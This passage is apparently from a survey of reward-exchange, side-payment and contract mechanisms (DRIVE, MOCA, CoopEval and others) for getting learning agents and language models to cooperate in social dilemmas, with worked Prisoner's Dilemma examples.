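Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange) to avoid this problem by computing payments from the rewards themselves:

1. After a move, an agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
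3. The reporting agent adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it.

Suppose player 1 keeps defecting while player 2 cooperates. Player 1 reports 0, player 2's average is −3, and the difference is −3. Player 1 ends up with −3 and player 2 with 0, so the two players have swapped payoffs. If both players act alike, the difference is zero and their payoffs don't change.

| Player 1's reward | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
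|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1 | 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever player 2 does, so it is dominant. If p₁ and p₂ are the players' probabilities of cooperating, player 1's expected reward changes from −2 − p₁ + 2p₂ to −2 + 2p₁ − p₂. Each player gets what the other would have got in the original game, so each learns to do what benefits the other.

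The full swap depends on repeated exploitation. If the two players have mostly cooperated, player 2's average is about −1. A single defection then gives player 1 about 0 + (−1 − 0) = −1, the same as cooperating. The defection also lowers player 2's average, so player 1 loses a little in later rounds, but an occasional defection reduces player 1's reward by much less than one would expect from the table.

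With several neighbours, the reporting agent adds only the lowest difference, so the most exploited neighbour sets the penalty. The payments therefore no longer balance. If two cooperators each send back −3, the defector loses 3 and each cooperator gains 3.

### When the payoffs change during training

If all payoffs double, DRIVE's payments double too, so cooperation stays dominant without any retuning. Altmann and colleagues tested this against MATE, LIO, which learns an incentive function, and inequity aversion. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of 10 episodes, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the coin game with two and four agents (Coin-2 and Coin-4), and Harvest with 12 agents. Besides a standard setting, they used four kinds of payoff change:

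| Change | What the payoffs are multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Linear increase | 1 at the start, rising to 5 |
| Exponential decay | 1 at the start, falling to about 0.02 |
| Steps | 10 at the start, then 11, 12 and 13 |
| Damped cosine | 1 at the start, then swinging down to 0 and back as the peaks shrink |

In the standard setting, DRIVE was about as cooperative as the best methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma. DRIVE and MATE did best in the other games, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The first three changes hardly affected DRIVE. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the payoffs neared zero, which briefly removes the dilemma, but it then recovered. MATE withstood only the linear increase in Harvest, and in some of the other cases it did worse than ordinary learners.

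LIO lost much of its cooperation in every game except Coin-4, where none of the changes affected it much. Before the changes, it was already less cooperative than DRIVE and MATE in that game. The damped cosine hurt it most.

The cap on LIO's payments may be part of the reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cap of 3 was too low throughout the step changes and after the first 2,000 epochs of the linear increase. A low cap can't explain LIO's losses when payoffs shrink, but payments of up to 3 are then very large compared with the game's own rewards, so small errors in them may do more damage. A designer who knew how the payoffs would change could adjust the cap, but Altmann and colleagues object that nobody may know this in practice.

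These tests favour DRIVE in some ways. Altmann and colleagues were testing their own method, and all four changes scale and shift every agent's rewards by the same amounts, the kind of change they prove DRIVE can handle. If only one agent's rewards drifted, the agents would be comparing rewards on different scales. Altmann and colleagues also took the results for LOLA from earlier publications instead of rerunning it.

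### What happens if agents don't report honestly

DRIVE assumes that agents report their rewards and averages truthfully. If a defector paired with a cooperator doesn't report its reward, it keeps the full 0 and the cooperator gets −3, as in the original game. Reporting doesn't change what two cooperators get and only lowers what a defector gets, so an agent that could choose would do best to defect and not report. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't report also loses the benefits of the exchange, but in this game it loses nothing.

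False replies can also be profitable. Suppose both players cooperate and player 1 truthfully reports −1. If player 2 claims an average of −10, the difference is −9, so player 1 loses 9 and player 2 gains 9. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could lead to unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation.

Larger groups tolerate more missing replies, since one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its reward. But the researchers concede that agents that always defect and never report escape every scheme that relies on agents' own reports. None of this affected their experiments, because the exchange was programmed rather than learned, but it would matter if competing owners ran the agents.

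### Announced offers between rational players

Players can instead choose the payments themselves. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) studies players who, before the game, make public, binding offers to pay each other depending on how it turns out. The players know all the payoffs and respond to offers immediately, without learning, because the offers change which actions are rational.

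Jackson and Wilkie found that players who can offer each other payments may still fail to reach an efficient outcome, meaning the one with the highest total payoff. When both sides make offers, each uses them to change the game in its own favour rather than to raise the total. Many economists had expected such players to reach an efficient outcome because a suitable payment can leave both better off.

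Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma about contributing to a public good. If both players contribute, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get 0. A lone contributor gets −1, and the other player gets 4. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, shows how an agreement to contribute fails in this game, even if players can refuse payments. Suppose both are about to contribute and get 2 each. Player 1 instead refuses all payments from player 2, and promises player 2 a payment of 1.5 if player 2 contributes and player 1 does not. Player 1 is then better off not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can foresee this but still contributes, because −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 is better than 0. Player 1 ends up with 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is more than the 2 from both contributing.

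To persuade the other player to be the lone cooperator, player 1 has to pay slightly more than P − S. The trick therefore benefits player 1 only if T − (P − S) is greater than R, that is, if greed (T − R) is greater than fear (P − S). In Jackson and Wilkie's example, greed is 2 and fear is 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, both are 1, so the trick would leave player 1 with slightly less than the −1 it gets from mutual cooperation.

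If player 2 has promised to pay 1 for player 1's cooperation, no offer by player 1 can earn it more than −1. When player 1 cooperates with probability q, player 2 can guarantee itself at least −2 + q by defecting, even after keeping its promise. The two players' rewards add up to −4 + q + p₂, where p₂ is the probability that player 2 cooperates. That leaves player 1 at most −2 + p₂, which is no more than −1 because p₂ is at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if both players promise exactly 1, although either player would earn the same by defecting.

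Offers can also do harm in games that already have an efficient equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on Chicken. In the best outcome, player 1 swerves and gets 1, while player 2 drives straight and gets 2. Player 1 promises player 2 a payment of 20 if this happens. Swerving would then leave player 1 far worse off, so player 2 expects player 1 to drive straight, and swerves. Player 1 gets 2 without having to pay the 20, player 2 gets 0, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

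A naive learner in player 2's position would start to swerve only after player 1 had begun to drive straight on more often.

### Making offers depend on agreement

Yamada finds that refusal alone doesn't solve the problem, but linking offers and acceptances does. Each player accepts payments only if everybody has made the agreed offers, and each offer takes effect only if everybody accepts. If a player changes its offer to gain an advantage, all the payments lapse and the players return to an equilibrium of the original game. Efficient outcomes can then be equilibria for any number of players, provided nobody is worse off than in the equilibrium they would fall back on.

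Geffner and colleagues get a similar result by having players commit in small steps. In one of their games, each player chooses A or B. Each gets 0 if both choose A, and −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. A transfer from player 1 could make both better off choosing B, but with a single offer, player 1 has no reason to pay more than 1. That is enough to make both choosing B an equilibrium, but it leaves player 2 with −2, less than the 0 it gets when both choose A.

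In the stepwise version, player 1 can promise at most 1 more per step, and either player can end the process. The plan is for player 1 to promise 1 more in each of six steps, which gives final payoffs of 4 and 3. If player 1 misses a step, the players stop and both choose A. The cap prevents player 1 from changing the game so much in one step that both choosing A is no longer an equilibrium. Player 2's threat to stop and choose A is therefore credible, so player 2 can hold out for a better share.

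These results show that efficient equilibria exist, but they don't show that players will find them. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gain, so that players don't have to settle who gets how much. It is also hard to predict from the equilibria how naive learners will behave, because they would first have to learn to carry out the threat.

### Contracts that learners propose and accept

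Christoffersen and colleagues let reinforcement learning agents make binding agreements. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the contract applies for the whole game. Agents can still choose any move, but the contract changes the reward they learn from.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, suppose the contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to the other player. If both defect, the payments cancel out. If only one defects, both get −1.5. Cooperating is therefore better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Both players should accept the contract, because they each expect −1 with it and −2 without it.

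Christoffersen and colleagues prove a more general result for games where agents can see everything. If one agent can propose any contract, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out. The proposer must leave every other agent at least what it would get by refusing and can keep the rest, so it gains by making the total as large as possible.

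The proposer therefore also keeps the entire gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 can add a signing fee of 1 to the contract above. Player 2 then gets −1 − 1 = −2, the same as it would get by refusing, and player 1 gets 0. Letting more than one agent propose doesn't necessarily help, because an agent may then choose a contract that leads to a state where the other has to offer it more, and the total reward can be lower than the best possible.

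In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts was enough in simple games but did badly in some complex ones, such as Cleanup with four or eight agents. They attribute this to proposers settling on poor contracts before agents had learned to respond properly to better ones. In their method, MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), agents spend the first nine tenths of training playing under randomly drawn contracts and learning what to do under each. The researchers then freeze how the agents play and train them only to propose and accept contracts.

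In the games with movement, agents trained with MOCA nearly always earned at least as much total reward as a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where there was hardly any dilemma because the agents had plenty of room. In a simple public-goods game, MOCA did worse than the single controller.

MOCA also removes the delay between paying and benefiting that makes naive givers fail. By the time an agent learns what to propose, its partners already respond to each contract within the episode, so its return includes both the payment and the resulting cooperation. The partners' play is frozen by then, so the proposer can't be paying to change how they learn to play, which makes this exchange rather than deliberate shaping under the definition used here.

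Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the form of each contract and left only one number open, so the agents didn't have to work out what to pay for. In Cleanup, for example, the number was the payment for each piece of waste cleaned, up to 0.2, paid in equal shares by the other agents. The researchers regard having to design contracts by hand as an obstacle to using them in more realistic settings.

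### The least reward that agents have to share

In a simpler agreement, agents commit once, before the game, to sharing a fixed fraction of whatever they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask what fraction of their own reward agents can keep while still making the best joint behaviour a dominant strategy for each of them. They call the largest such fraction the self-interest level. The smaller it is, the harder it is to get self-interested agents to cooperate.

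In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, suppose both players keep a fraction s of their reward and give the rest to each other. Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2. After sharing, the player who cooperates loses s and gains 2(1 − s). Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 2(1 − s) ≥ s, which means each player must give away at least one third of its reward. In the earlier example, where only player 2 shared, it had to give away half. Less is enough when both share, because player 1 then also passes on part of what it loses by cooperating.

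The next table compares this minimum with the other arrangements. It gives player 1's reward, with its own move first:

| Arrangement | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Token of 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| DRIVE, after repeated exploitation | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Each promises 1 for cooperation | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
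| Contract with a payment of 1.5 for defecting | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Each shares one third | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Sharing one third has the same effect as promising 1 for cooperation. Both are minimum arrangements that leave the players indifferent, so a learner would need slightly more to have a reason to cooperate.

Willis and colleagues found that the minimum agents have to share depends on how they affect one another. In some games it doesn't rise with the number of agents, while in others agents have to share nearly everything. Suppose, for example, that each of n agents in a public-goods game can contribute 1 to a pot, which grows by half before the agents split it equally. Each contribution takes 1 from the contributor and gives every agent, including the contributor, 1.5/n. If each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, contributing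 changes its final reward by 1.5/n − s. Contributing therefore doesn't lower an agent's reward as long as s is at most 1.5/n, which is half with three agents and a tenth with 15.

As with contracts, the payment changes what is rational from the first move. The agents make a single decision, whereas LIO and agents with a gift action have to learn a payment for every situation. But somebody has to calculate the fraction beforehand, which requires knowing the game, and somebody has to enforce the agreement. Willis and colleagues leave the method of enforcement open.

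### Contracts between language models

Language-model agents can read a contract and respond to it without training on the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, on four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the contract condition, each player proposed a contract, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

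The researchers also tried three arrangements without payments. Players could meet repeatedly, see a new partner's past behaviour, or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan they knew in advance. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After shifting towards the most successful models |
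|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.23–0.32 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The second column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Without any arrangement, this selection drove out the remaining cooperators, while with contracts it drove out most of the models that had handled contracts badly. The models' parameters never changed, so the payments worked entirely by changing which choices were rational. When models explained their decisions, they mostly cited self-interest and strategy.

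In the public-goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder for the models. In that game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns, so a contract has to correct two different incentives.

Contracts helped some models more than others. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than each player gets when all cooperate, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice when contracts were available. They point out that rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium, so the high scores depended on the models expecting each other to accept.

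They cite Jackson and Wilkie for the claim that one-sided offers can't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this is too general. Greed and fear are equal in their version of the game, so promises of exactly 1 can support cooperation, as shown above.

### Refusing payments and holding out for more

Kong and colleagues leave open what would happen if agents could refuse LASE's gifts. A naive recipient would have little reason to learn to refuse them, because refusing a positive gift only lowers its reward in that episode. But the recipient that ended up below zero in the asymmetric Escape Room would have done better to refuse from the start, although the benefit would have come many updates later.

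Holding out for a larger share raises the same problem. Under the contract with a payment of 1.5 for defecting, player 1 might ask for a signing fee of 0.8. Player 2 then gets −1.8 if it accepts and −2 if it refuses, so refusing lowers its reward by 0.2. If repeated refusals taught player 1 to ask for only 0.2, player 2 would gain 0.6 in every later episode. A naive player 2 doesn't take this into account, so it learns to accept any fee below 1, and player 1 learns to ask for more.

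Player 2 does resist high fees to some extent, but only by accident. Its incentive to accept is 1 minus the fee, so at a fee of 0.95 it learns to accept only a twentieth as fast as it would with no fee. A proposer that asks for a high fee may therefore be refused many times, and earn less as a result, before player 2 learns to accept. Refusing on purpose would be deliberate shaping too, and would require the same foresight as paying does, because player 2 would have to give up reward now to change what player 1 learns to offer.
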